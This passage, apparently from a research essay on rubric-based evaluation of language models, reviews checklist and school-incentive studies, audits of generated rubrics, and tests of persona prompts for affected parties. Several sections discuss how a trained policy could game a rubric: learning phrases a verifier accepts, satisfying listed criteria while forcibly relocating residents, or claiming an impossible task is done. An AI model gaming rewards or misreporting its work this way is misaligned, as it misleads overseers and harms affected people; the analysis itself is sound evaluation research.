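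Results at another hospital are harder to explain this way. Its teams carried out all six measured safety steps for 94.1 percent of patients before the checklist was introduced and 94.2 percent afterward, yet the complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The checklist also required team introductions and briefings, which may have improved communication, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how faithfully teams carried them out. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study. The drops in deaths and complications remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for whether an observer was in the operating room, which rules out an observer's presence as the whole explanation but not a broader effect of knowing about the study.

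A much larger test followed in Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals adopted one, covering more than 215,000 procedures. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

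The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped develop the checklist and took part in the eight-hospital study, objects in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small to detect a modest benefit. Urbach and colleagues reply that it was large enough to detect the dramatic benefits reported earlier, which is a different point. Both are right, because the Ontario estimate is compatible with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. That range excludes the near-halving of deaths at the eight hospitals but includes the 18 percent reduction that Gawande cites from 74 American veterans' hospitals, where staff received a day of team training.

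Gawande also points out that about a fifth of the Ontario procedures were eye operations, which almost nobody dies from. If these easy cases had hidden a large benefit, it should have appeared among riskier ones. The death rate after emergency procedures fell from 4.51 to 4.12 percent, about the same relative change as in the whole sample and again not statistically significant.

A more convincing objection is that many teams may not have used the checklist properly. Ontario's overall reported compliance never fell below 98 percent after June 2010, though some individual hospitals reported less. Nobody audited these figures, according to *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, a reply whose four authors include two leaders of the earlier study's Toronto site. Gawande describes a similar mandate in the United Kingdom, where hospitals reported almost universal adoption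 but observers saw teams follow the critical elements in only 9 percent of cases. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90 percent of operations, but the share who finished it varied widely.

Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams completed the whole checklist in 39 percent of operations. The odds of death for those patients were 77 percent lower than before the hospital introduced the checklist, while the odds for other patients did not fall. Urbach and colleagues think selection, rather than completing the checklist, explains much of this difference. Teams may, for example, skip items in the emergencies where patients are most likely to die.

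Lucian Leape, a former surgeon who studies patient safety, offers another explanation in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015). He sees the checklist as a way to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, and thinks Ontario ordered hospitals to use it without giving them enough support. The province required no formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used a special intervention or educational program.

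The original benefit may also have been smaller than it looked. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use a checklist, and Urbach and colleagues note that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found uneven results. Checklists most likely help modestly when teams use them seriously, and the first study probably overstated the typical effect.

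Neither study shows whether checklists made teams neglect steps that were not listed. In Ontario, deep-vein clots rose from 0.03 to 0.07 percent of procedures, and prolonged ventilator use rose from 0.08 to 0.12 percent. However, the researchers tested 17 specific complications, so some could have risen by chance, and nothing links either increase to a step missing from the checklist.

The surgical results support giving language-model judges lists as reminders. A judge that would call forced relocation harmful if asked, but overlooks it in a long plan, should do better if a criterion mentions it. A hurried surgeon can skip items on a list, but software can require the judge to give a verdict on every criterion, though the judge may still answer carelessly.

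The comparison is weaker for a policy trained to satisfy the list. A surgeon wants the patient to survive and would care about bleeding even if no item mentioned it. Training rewards a policy for attending to an unlisted consideration only when doing so helps with a listed one. The policy is more like an Ontario hospital that could report 98 percent compliance whether or not the conversations in its operating rooms had changed.

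### Rewarding schools for tested subjects

School accountability programs show what happens when people's rewards depend on a list. In 1996 Chicago began holding back students in certain grades who scored too low in reading and math, and putting schools on probation if too few of their students read at the national norm. Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) used individual students' records to compare scores with earlier trends in the city and with those in other large Midwestern districts. Reading and math scores rose sharply on the test used for these decisions.

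Illinois also gave its own test, which had much lower stakes for Chicago's students and teachers. The policy did not raise younger students' scores on it. Jacob examined answers to individual questions and concluded that the gains on the high-stakes test came from skills specific to that test and from greater student effort. Teachers also shifted away from science and social studies, placed more students in special education, and held some back before they reached a grade where the test counted.

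These responses correspond to different failures of a rubric. The shift away from science resembles a policy sacrificing something the rubric ignores. That doesn't explain the flat scores on the state test, because reading and math were on the list. In those subjects, students got better at satisfying the measure without improving as much at what it was supposed to measure, much as a policy can learn the phrases that a verifier accepts.

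Chicago adopted its policy everywhere at once, so Jacob had to rely on comparisons with other places and years. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomized trial in Kenya that rewarded primary school teachers for their students' exam scores. Scores rose on the exams linked to the rewards but not on other exams. Teachers did not come to school more often or assign more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions.

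Rewards do not always have this effect. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a randomized trial in rural India in which teachers at some schools could earn bonuses for their students' math and language scores. After two years, students at those schools scored higher by 0.27 standard deviations in math and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which earned no bonus. This fits the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model where work on a measured task makes unmeasured work easier; for example, a child who reads better can learn more from a science book.

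The effect of rewards depends less on human psychology than the other findings about people do, because it requires only that a system can raise its score by changing how it divides limited effort or space. But the size of the effect in schools is a poor guide to its size in training. Teachers have a fixed number of hours to divide between subjects, and many care about science whether or not anyone tests it. A policy has different limits, and training can adjust its behavior over thousands of rounds of scoring.

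Jacob's method applies to trained policies more readily than his numbers do. He could tell that the gains were narrow because Illinois gave a second test that Chicago's teachers had little reason to prepare students for. Judging a trained policy's outputs without the rubric can show whether its gains are narrow too, as long as developers don't also use that judgment to choose which version to keep, since that would make it another high-stakes test.

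## Audits of what generated rubrics leave out

Researchers check what a model-written rubric leaves out by comparing it with criteria that experts wrote for the same task without seeing the rubric. A matcher, usually another language model, checks whether each expert criterion has an equivalent in the rubric. The rubric's coverage is the share of expert criteria that do.

Suppose experts would judge the city's ten-year plan on income, health, satisfaction, freedom to refuse and later generations. A model writes eight criteria: three about income, two about health, one about satisfaction and two about the document's layout. It has covered three of the five expert criteria, or 60 percent. Its precision, the share of its own criteria that match something on the expert list, is six out of eight, or 75 percent.

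A generated rubric can have high precision and still leave out an important criterion. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to write criteria for four kinds of text. They then measured the share of distinct criteria that corresponded to human ones, which is close to precision. Averaged across the models, this share was 82 to 91 percent for chat and dialogue, and 49 to 73 percent for summaries of news articles and biomedical papers. The human criteria for news summaries are coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. A model that listed only coherence, fluency and relevance would get a perfect score on this measure, even though none of its criteria is meant to catch false statements.

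Judges can also interpret a criterion differently even when it appears on both lists. When several models applied criteria written by GPT-4o, their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 on the coherence of dialogue and 0.16 on the accuracy of biomedical summaries.

### What models miss

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage directly. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had already chosen the better one, on tasks that include chat, coding, science and safety. The researchers kept only difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse response was at least one and a half times as long or looked more polished. Annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria, usually four to six per task, from the instruction alone, so the responses could not influence them. The researchers then audited five published methods for generating rubrics: Auto-Rubric, RocketEval,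 CheckEval, TICK and OpenRubric.

| Method | Criteria per task | Coverage of human criteria | Generated criteria that match no human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

Even the best method, CheckEval, missed almost half of the human criteria. Zhang and colleagues think it probably did best because it starts from broad criteria that people chose. Auto-Rubric wrote three times as many criteria as RocketEval but covered only 5 points more.

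Many of the model-written criteria that matched nothing on the human list may be reasonable, although the researchers call them hallucinations. When a model rated how necessary each criterion was, it placed 17.9 percent of model-written criteria in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements, compared with 10.1 percent of human-written ones. The 17.9 percent is far below the share of model-written criteria that went unmatched.

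Judges were much more accurate with human-written rubrics than with ones they generated themselves. DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the response that people preferred in 38.8 percent of pairs with no rubric, 57.8 percent with its own rubric and 84.9 percent with the human one. (Guessing would give 50 percent, but the researchers had chosen pairs likely to mislead a judge.) Across seven models, replacing the model's own rubric with the human one raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. Human evaluators also did worse with generated rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, they were right 92 percent of the time with human rubrics and 61 percent with rubrics written by Gemini.

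Omissions probably explain only part of this gap. Gemini-3-Flash was right 75.4 percent of the time with two randomly chosen human criteria per task, but 58.0 percent with a full rubric it had generated itself. Two criteria are a third to a half of a typical human list, about the same share that the generated rubrics covered. The generated criteria that matched no human criterion therefore probably also lowered accuracy, by giving credit for things that people did not care about.

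Many of the missing criteria concern whether to do what the user asked at all. In one example, the user asks for Java code that converts any SQL database query to MongoDB's format and handles "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human-written rubric requires a response to say so, state which queries it supports and write code for those. The model-written rubric instead requires particular libraries and programming patterns. A partial converter that claims to handle everything passes this rubric, while an honest response with a limited scope fails it. People chose the honest response and rejected the other for "misleading completeness".

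Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that makes up a rate of 3 percent passes.

The results were worst on safety tasks, where the right response is often a refusal. Gemini-3-Flash picked the preferred response in 25.3 percent of safety pairs with its own rubrics, much worse than guessing, and in 91.3 percent with human rubrics. One generated rubric gave credit for graphic details that the model should have refused to provide.

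These generated rubrics all assume that the task is possible, fully specified and acceptable. Chen and colleagues use the term "implicit expectations" for requirements that users have but don't state. A policy trained on a rubric that omits these requirements could get a higher reward for reporting that it finished an impossible task than for reporting that the task can't be done.

Models also miss details of the user's situation. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared rubrics written by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, with physicians' rubrics for questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. One question comes from someone in labor at a rural health post that has no surgery unit. The model's ten criteria include warning signs and rapid transfer to a better-equipped facility. Unlike the physicians' criteria, they don't mention working with the post's staff until transport arrives,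 or penalize advice that a person in labor could not carry out alone, such as rotating the baby's shoulders.

Giving the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions reduced the share of missed criteria from 56.4 to 41.2 percent. It also produced more duplicate criteria, such as a reward for urging transfer and a penalty for failing to urge it.

### Criteria that a system finds and then discards

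Sometimes a model lists a consideration, but it is lost when the list is shortened. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, measured this loss on its own, using due diligence tasks, the checks that a company makes before a deal. They tested their system on four, each with an instruction and 5 to 17 documents. The expert rubrics contain 58 to 73 criteria, many of them very specific. One requires the summary to give the total contract value of $43.2 million.

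The system searches the documents for candidate criteria by asking a model to propose them freely, going through contracts provision by provision, following companies and other entities from one document to another, and checking whether the analysis reflects each stated fact. A further step adds figures and references to criteria that lack them. After removing duplicates, the system had 336 to 478 candidates per task, which together covered 87.6 percent of the expert criteria.

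A rubric of 400 criteria would be hard to use. With equal weights, a policy that failed one criterion would lose only 0.25 percent of the score. The system therefore ranks its candidate criteria so that a user can keep only the best. The top 60, about as many as the experts wrote, covered just 34.9 percent of the expert criteria.

To find out how much of this loss came from the ranking, Karkehabadi and colleagues also used the expert list to choose from the same candidates, at each step taking the one that covered the largest number of remaining expert criteria. This method can't be used in practice because it requires the list that the system is meant to reproduce, but it shows what a better choice could have achieved.

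| Criteria kept | Coverage with the system's own ranking | Coverage when choosing with the expert list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The 60-item rubric therefore misses 65.1 percent of the expert criteria. The system never generated 12.4 percent of the expert criteria, and it generated the other 52.7 percent but ranked them too low to include.

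This happens because the system ranks candidates by recurrence. It represents the meaning of each candidate as a list of numbers, then scores the candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbors. The score doesn't fall when the rubric already contains the same point. Suppose the candidates for the city plan include six versions of "raises household income", each with a similarity of 0.9 to the other five, and one criterion about groundwater, whose average similarity to its five nearest neighbors is 0.4. The income criteria score 0.9 and the groundwater criterion scores 0.4, so all six items in a six-item rubric would be about income.

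Ranking considerations by how often they come up is a poor way to protect the ones a judge ignores. A model would probably weigh something it keeps mentioning even without a list. A judge could easily overlook a consideration that comes up once in 400 candidates, but the ranking puts it near the bottom.

Using a model to select candidates lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and coverage. F1 fell by 9.8 points both when the model removed weak candidates individually and when it picked a representative from each group of similar candidates. Dropping the 30 percent of candidates with the lowest recurrence scores raised F1 by 6.6 points, so recurrence helps to remove bad candidates even though it orders the rest badly.

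How many considerations the system found depended on how it searched. Going through contracts by provision added 10 points of coverage, following entities across documents added 9, and starting from stated facts added 6. Generating more criteria with the existing searches added at most 1.5 points. RubricBench results also suggest that sampling more rubrics helps little, since GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0 percent with 4 rubrics per task and 46.8 percent with 32. Repair methods such as *Rubricon* (2026) and *RubricArmor* (2026) try to add what a first draft missed.

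For the city plan, this suggests asking what happens to each neighborhood, each natural resource and each decade in turn, instead of asking ten times what the plan might affect. The gains may be smaller than in due diligence, where the documents contain most of what the experts want checked, because no document lists a plan's effects on people not yet born.

### Estimating how much is still missing

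Outside an audit, developers have no expert list to compare with. They could try to estimate what is missing from how much two generated lists overlap. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch another 100. If 20 of those have marks, the first catch was about a fifth of the population, so there are about 500 fish. For two lists, the estimate is

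total = (items on list A × items on list B) / items on both

Karkehabadi and colleagues provide figures to test this with. On two tasks, they compared their system with a single request to the same model. The single request covered 82.9 percent of the expert criteria, their system covered 89.5 percent, and the two together covered 93.4 percent. Both lists must therefore have included 82.9 + 89.5 − 93.4, or 79.0 percent. The following calculation is only an illustration and does not come from the paper. If the two lists were independent, the estimated total would be

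0.829 × 0.895 / 0.790 = 0.939

of the reference list. A developer who knew only the two lists would conclude that together they contained almost everything, with just 0.5 percent of the reference list still to find. In fact, 6.6 percent was missing, about 13 times as much.

The estimate fails because the lists are not independent. The researchers' system found 95 percent of the expert criteria that the single request had found, but only 61 percent of those it had missed. Some criteria were easy for both methods to find and others were hard for both, as expected when the same model produced both lists. Two lists that agree closely may be nearly complete or may have the same gaps, and there is no way to tell which from their overlap. Two tasks are too few to establish how large this error usually is, but similar generators will tend to make the estimate too low.

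### Whether meeting the criteria improves an answer

Coverage counts every expert criterion equally, including those that almost any competent answer already meets. Optimization can raise a score only on criteria that an answer still fails, so a rubric's coverage of those criteria matters most.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested generated rubrics on 105 HealthBench questions. They had GPT-5.6-Terra answer each question, then edit its answer as little as possible to meet every criterion in a generated rubric. They then checked the edited answers against the physicians' rubrics. When Opus-5 wrote the generated rubrics, the edits produced a net gain equal to 11 percent of the physician criteria that the original answers had failed. With rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was not statistically distinguishable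 from zero.

Making answers worse had a much larger effect. When the model edited its answers to fail every generated criterion, they also stopped meeting 55 to 70 percent of the physician criteria they had met before. Part of this loss came from the edits cutting the answers to 42 percent of their original length on average, which removed good material of every kind.

However, a difference remained when the researchers edited answers to change one criterion at a time. Edits that made answers worse shortened them by only 8 percent. Making an answer fail a generated criterion it had met left the physicians' criteria unaffected about half the time, compared with 82 to 87 percent of the time when the edit made it meet one it had failed.

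A generated rubric may therefore help detect when answers get worse but be a poor guide to improving good ones. One likely reason is that models and physicians agree on the obvious requirements, which a strong model's answers already meet, and disagree more about the rest. Skalnes and colleagues did not find this pattern in answers from Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. A single edit is also much milder than training.

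### Unreliable matches and incomplete expert lists

Every coverage figure depends on what counts as a match. Skalnes and colleagues found that F1 fell from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other. Dhole and Agichtein's model, given physicians' rubrics as examples, missed 41.2 percent of criteria when a match required a similarity of at least 0.2, but only 2.4 percent when the threshold was 0.1.

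The 53.8 percent from RubricBench and the 87.6 percent for due diligence are not comparable, partly because the two matchers use different standards. The RubricBench matcher counts two criteria as equivalent only if they would pass and fail essentially the same responses, while the due diligence matcher counts them as equivalent if they state the same requirement. The due diligence figure also comes from hundreds of candidates per task, compared with about 15 for RubricBench.

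Matchers make mistakes as well. In RubricBench, people agreed with the matcher on 79 percent of 200 sampled criteria, and some of that agreement would occur by chance. Karkehabadi and colleagues did not have people check their matches, and used the same model to write and match the criteria.

*GenRubric* (2026) avoids matching by comparing how generated and expert rubrics rank the same responses to 700 questions from healthcare, finance, law and research. But Skalnes and colleagues point out that two rubrics can rank existing responses almost identically even when improving a response's score on one barely changes its score on the other.

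Expert lists have gaps too. For each RubricBench task, two annotators wrote rubrics independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on. This removes personal preferences, but it can also remove an important point that only one annotator noticed, much as ranking by recurrence does. On HealthBench, Skalnes and colleagues compared physicians' answers with answers a model had written to satisfy the rubric for an unrelated question. The physicians' answers scored higher on the expert rubrics only about 60 percent of the time, so either the answers or the rubrics must often be incomplete.

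An audit cannot detect what the experts missed. If a model's list includes a real consideration that the experts overlooked, the audit counts it as an error, and if neither list includes it, the audit misses it too. If the experts who wrote the city's reference list had forgotten later generations, a rubric with their other four criteria would have had 100 percent coverage. Adding more experts of the same kind might not help, because they could share the same blind spot. Asking the people a plan affects may bring up different considerations.

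## Tests of models speaking for affected parties

Consulting everyone a plan affects takes time and money, so researchers have tried having a language model speak for them. The model lists the affected parties and states the concerns of each from that party's position, and then a person or a program combines the answers. To get each party's concerns, researchers usually use a persona prompt, which tells a model to speak or judge as a member of a named group. A judge that overlooks forced moves when it reads the city's Plan C as a whole might notice them if told to read it as a tenant who would have to leave.

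### Generated stakeholders in use

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, had GPT-4o speak for absent parties at a three-day assembly where 19 students drew up recommendations for making their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and already cared about the subject, and no staff or faculty took part. While small groups discussed what to ask a panel of experts, software transcribed the conversation, and GPT-4o used the transcript to invent three people whose views were missing, typically someone like a local business owner or a member of the university's facilities staff. Each had a biography, a list of disagreements with the students, a list of what the discussion had left out, and a question for the panel.

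The students gave the tool an average rating of 6.16 for sparking discussion of missing perspectives, but 5.42 for its questions. Two questions they recommended for the panel, about what sustainability policies would cost small businesses, closely resembled questions from the generated business owners. The students didn't use most of the other generated questions, and some found them too general or already covered. This may be partly because the prompt instructed the model to keep its questions "relatively general, not too specific to the background of the stakeholder".

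The trial had no comparison group, and nobody asked real business owners or facilities staff whether the personas represented their views. It is therefore evidence that people find generated stakeholders useful, but not that the stakeholders are accurate. One student worried that the tool would become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

People at the assembly decided which concerns to take seriously. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) automated that step too. They studied a medical diagnosis assistant, a self-driving vehicle and a fraud detector. For each system, GPT-4o named nine stakeholders, of whom three were users, three were people the system affects directly and three were people it affects indirectly. A risk assessment tool then listed each stakeholder's risks repeatedly, using six paraphrases of the same description. The researchers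 kept a risk for a stakeholder only if it came up for every paraphrase that produced any risks. They counted a conflict when a risk remained on one stakeholder's list but not another's.

By this measure, stakeholders disagreed about 20 of 30 risks for the fraud detector, 14 of 25 for the vehicle and 10 of 47 for the medical assistant. Some of these conflicts may come from the filter. If the tool raised a genuine concern for 90 percent of paraphrases, the concern would pass all six only 53 percent of the time, so two stakeholders who shared it would appear to disagree about half the time. A lack of conflict is also hard to interpret, because a risk that came up for several stakeholders but passed the filter for none of them counts as agreement.

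Yadav and colleagues chose the strict filter to remove risks that depend on a particular wording, and note that users can relax it. Users should probably relax it when the goal is to find what a judge has ignored, because a concern that comes up only once may be one the judge missed. Here too, every stakeholder was synthetic, and the researchers didn't compare the results with real people's views.

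### Model comments and real comments

American rulemaking provides such a comparison, because federal agencies publish proposed regulations, invite comments from anyone, and must respond to the significant ones. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026 and used 558 rulemakings to build a test called DOCKETBench. They used language models to help divide each proposed rule into provisions, such as a single requirement or permission, and each comment into claims about those provisions. They merged near-identical form letters so that a mass campaign would count once. This left 43,371 distinct human claims.

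The researchers then gave five models the provisions of each rule and asked what comments the public was likely to submit. In the persona version, they asked each model seven times, having it write as a regulated company, a labor union, an advocacy group, an expert organization, a state or local government, a law firm or an individual citizen. Each prompt also described the group's concerns, which for the union included worker safety, job protection and fair labor standards. The researchers then pooled the seven sets of claims.

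To score a model, software matches each of its claims with up to three of the most similar human claims on the same rule. GPT-4o-mini then labels each pair as making the same point, a related point, a different point or an opposing one, and only "same" counts as a match. Coverage and precision mean the same as in the rubric audits, with human claims in place of expert criteria. In a blind check of 52 pairs, a person agreed with GPT-4o-mini's label 87 percent of the time.

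| Model | Claims, plain prompt | Claims, seven personas | Coverage, plain | Coverage, personas | Precision, plain | Precision, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14,584 | 55,358 | 27.0% | 53.8% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26,139 | 84,490 | 40.4% | 58.7% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5 | 29,183 | 92,485 | 37.8% | 60.4% | 18.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30,112 | 16,653 | 33.3% | 45.6% | 30.3% | 32.5% |

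For the GPT models, personas raised coverage from 27–40 percent to 54–60 percent. That is a large gain for anyone trying to predict people's objections, especially since the plain prompt already told models to consider industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts.

However, the GPT models also wrote more than three times as many claims with personas, and only about a fifth of those matched a human claim. Extra claims give a model more chances to match a human claim. The software compares each model claim with at most three human ones, so the 47 claims per rule that GPT-5-mini wrote without personas allow about 140 comparisons, while the 151 it wrote with them allow about 450. To find out how much the personas themselves contributed, researchers could compare them with seven pooled runs of the plain prompt, a baseline that Spangher and colleagues did not test.

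Llama-3.3-70B's results are the best evidence that personas can do more than increase the number of claims. With personas, the model wrote about half as many claims, but its coverage rose by 12 points.

If personas worked as intended, the union persona should anticipate what unions say especially well. Spangher and colleagues tested this by checking how often each persona's matches fell on comments from its own group. The rate was 1.04 to 1.15 times what would be expected by chance, compared with 1.03 to 1.07 times for other groups. Writing as a union therefore made a model barely more likely to reproduce a real union's claims.

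Between 55 and 63 percent of model claims shared a topic with a human claim but made a point that was not in the retrieved comments. Another 8 to 17 percent had no close human counterpart. Some of these may still be good points, just as some generated criteria may be good even though they match nothing in an expert rubric.

### Whose concerns stayed thin

The models differed most from people in the kinds of argument they made. The figures below are for GPT-5-mini with the plain prompt.

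| Type of argument | Human claims | Model claims |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural, such as "this provision is unclear" | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Normative, such as appeals to fairness | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Technical | 22.1% | 16.9% |
| Legal | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| Economic | 13.6% | 5.1% |
| Experiential, based on the commenter's own life | 5.8% | 0.8% |

People also opposed provisions outright in 30.4 percent of their claims, compared with 5.1 percent of the model's. Most of the model's claims (85.9 percent) were requests for modifications. Personas had little effect in a separate comparison of full-length comments, changing every measure of argument and writing style by less than 8 points.

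This tendency could weaken the defense even when the model names the right party. A real tenant might refuse to move under Plan C, while a generated tenant might ask for clearer notice and a longer deadline. If the judge scored plans against the generated tenant's concerns, the system could satisfy them by adding a notice period and still move everyone by force.

About three quarters of labor unions' claims in the benchmark concern safety, compared with 6 percent of model claims. This is the clearest example of a subject that models largely missed. The plain prompt may have contributed, because unions were not on its list of groups to consider. The gap also depends heavily on aviation, since 46 percent of the labor claims come from Federal Aviation Administration rulemakings.

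However, the models seem to have missed a similar proportion of every group's claims, including those of unions. Spangher and colleagues compared each group's share of the matched claims with its share of the comments on the same rules. Averaged across runs, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.04 for every group. Matching errors could hide a bias of a few percent, but not a large one.

The groups differ more in how often models take their side. Spangher and colleagues looked at pairs in which a model and a person make a point about the same thing, and calculated how often the two agree rather than oppose each other. GPT-5-mini agreed with labor 48 percent of the time without personas and 47 percent with them. For industry, the figures were 60 and 56 percent. Llama-3.3-70B's agreement with labor rose from 26 percent without personas to 44 percent with them. Agreement varied more between individual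 personas than these pooled figures show. GPT-5 agreed with labor 76 percent of the time when it wrote as a government and 51 percent when it wrote as a private citizen.

Low agreement with labor isn't clear evidence of bias in the models, because other commenters also tend to disagree with unions. The measure is also questionable. Four other models checked pairs that GPT-4o-mini had labeled as opposing and confirmed the label only 18 to 33 percent of the time, although two other judges reproduced the gap between labor and the other groups.

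Models also both agreed with and opposed some human claims. This happened for 18 percent of the claims they took a position on, and for 33 percent of those from labor. A judge gets little help in scoring from a list with objections that a safety rule is both too strict and too weak.

Spangher and colleagues suspect that the formal language of proposed rules makes models write more like lawyers and agency staff, though they didn't test this. When they gave models facts drawn from comments on other rules, GPT-5's precision rose from 18.1 to 24.7 percent, and they conclude that models lack information more than instructions. But its coverage fell from 37.8 to 28.6 percent, and that loss matters more than the gain in precision when the purpose is to find what a judge has overlooked.

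The people affected may be the only ones who know some of the missing information. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a model playing a persona is no substitute for lived experience. It proposes that a model organize and compare perspectives while affected people correct how it represents them and challenge the weight it gives their concerns. For a city plan, residents could review a generated list much faster than write one, but they would need to be able to add to it as well as approve it.

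### Finding the moral considerations in a case

Personas may be unnecessary if models can name what matters when asked directly. *MoReBench* (2025) tests this with 1,000 moral dilemmas, for which moral philosophy experts wrote 23,018 criteria describing good reasoning. The researchers scored the reasoning that models produced before answering, or a summary of it for some commercial models. On average, this reasoning met about half of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, with scores ranging from 32 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69 percent for Qwen3-235B. In one dilemma about using AI for mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to mention patients.

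Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers had to list everything relevant, while the models only had to discuss the case. They gave models the philosophers' task on 100 of the dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's lists captured 89.0 percent of the human criteria, compared with 70.9 percent for its ordinary answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 53.5 to 86.2 percent. Models can therefore list many considerations that they leave out when they discuss a case. This is the strongest evidence for making a judge write a list before it scores.

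The size of the gain is less certain. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so the matching probably gives credit for fairly general points. Another of Zhu and Lazar's results suggests the same. When they had models rewrite 44 percent of the human criteria to be more general, the average score for ordinary answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent. They consider the original wording a flaw because the benchmark's instructions call for general criteria, but a judge may need the specific version. A plan can easily meet the criterion "considers residents' interests", while "considers residents who refuse to move" would count against Plan C.

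The models' lists also contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers' lists. Most of the difference comes from advice on how to reason, such as presenting both sides fairly or separating facts from assumptions. Among points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the models had 1,448 unique points and the philosophers had 1,330. Each side still found many points that the other had missed.

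These dilemmas are short, and someone has already chosen which facts to include. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes the task easier. Pairs of answers were compared by people who didn't know which came from models. On 12 published dilemmas, four of six models did better than the public at identifying what was morally relevant. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. On these, three models did worse than the public and none did better.

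The differences were modest. GPT-4o would win about 58 percent of comparisons with a human answer in the first experiment, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 41 percent in the second. The human answers were also the best of several for each case, and all six models are now old. The result still matters for long documents. A ten-year city plan might mention the sale of groundwater in one line of a budget table, and a judge has to detect that line before it can identify whom the sale affects.

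### Parties who file no comments

Animals and people not yet born cannot comment on a proposed rule. People who would be harmed by an unprecedented outcome could comment, but may not know they have a reason to. A reference list made from comments includes these groups' interests only when someone else raises them.

Environmental impact was the main concern in 44 percent of advocacy groups' comments, averaged across agencies. On one federal animal welfare rule, a commenter argued that humane care for birds required enrichment, which the proposal had not mentioned, and the final rule took up the idea. But such comments depend on someone noticing the problem and having time to write. DOCKETBench excludes rulemakings with fewer than three claims matched to a provision, so it cannot show what models would write about a rule that almost nobody noticed.

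The scoring can even penalize a model for speaking for these groups. Suppose people make ten points about the city plan and none concerns later generations. One model lists six claims, each matching a different human point, so its coverage is 60 percent and its precision is 100 percent. Another model makes the same six claims and adds two about groundwater for people born after 2050. Its coverage is still 60 percent, but its precision is only 75 percent. A developer who chose prompts by their DOCKETBench scores would prefer the first list.

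The persona prompts have a similar limit. All seven groups in DOCKETBench consist of people alive today or their organizations. Fulay and Roy's prompt required each missing stakeholder's age, income, profession and political leaning, so a river's fish or a child born in 2060 would be an unlikely answer, even though the assembly was discussing a target for 2050.

Adding such parties to a prompt takes almost no effort, and it may help more than adding another present-day group. A union persona is at best an easier way to get comments the city could get from the union itself, whereas the city can't ask people who will be born in 2060. A persona for them would reflect what today's writers imagine future people want, and nobody can check it with them. This hardly matters for some decisions, because people in 2060 will certainly need water. It matters more for questions such as how much growth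 they would give up to preserve a landscape.

Personas therefore improve coverage, but mostly where a judge needs the least help. The points they add are ones that living people already make in public, and a city could learn many of them by holding a consultation. The studies don't measure whether personas help with parties who cannot take part in a consultation.

Animal welfare researchers have tests that don't rely on comments. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes several, including MANTA, which uses ordinary questions with unstated consequences for animals. It records whether a model raises the issue unprompted and keeps its position through three rounds of pushback. The paper notes that these tests score what a model writes and don't show whether its concern for animals affects its actions when it has tools. Similarly, a judge could list later generations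 as an affected party and still give Plan C full marks.

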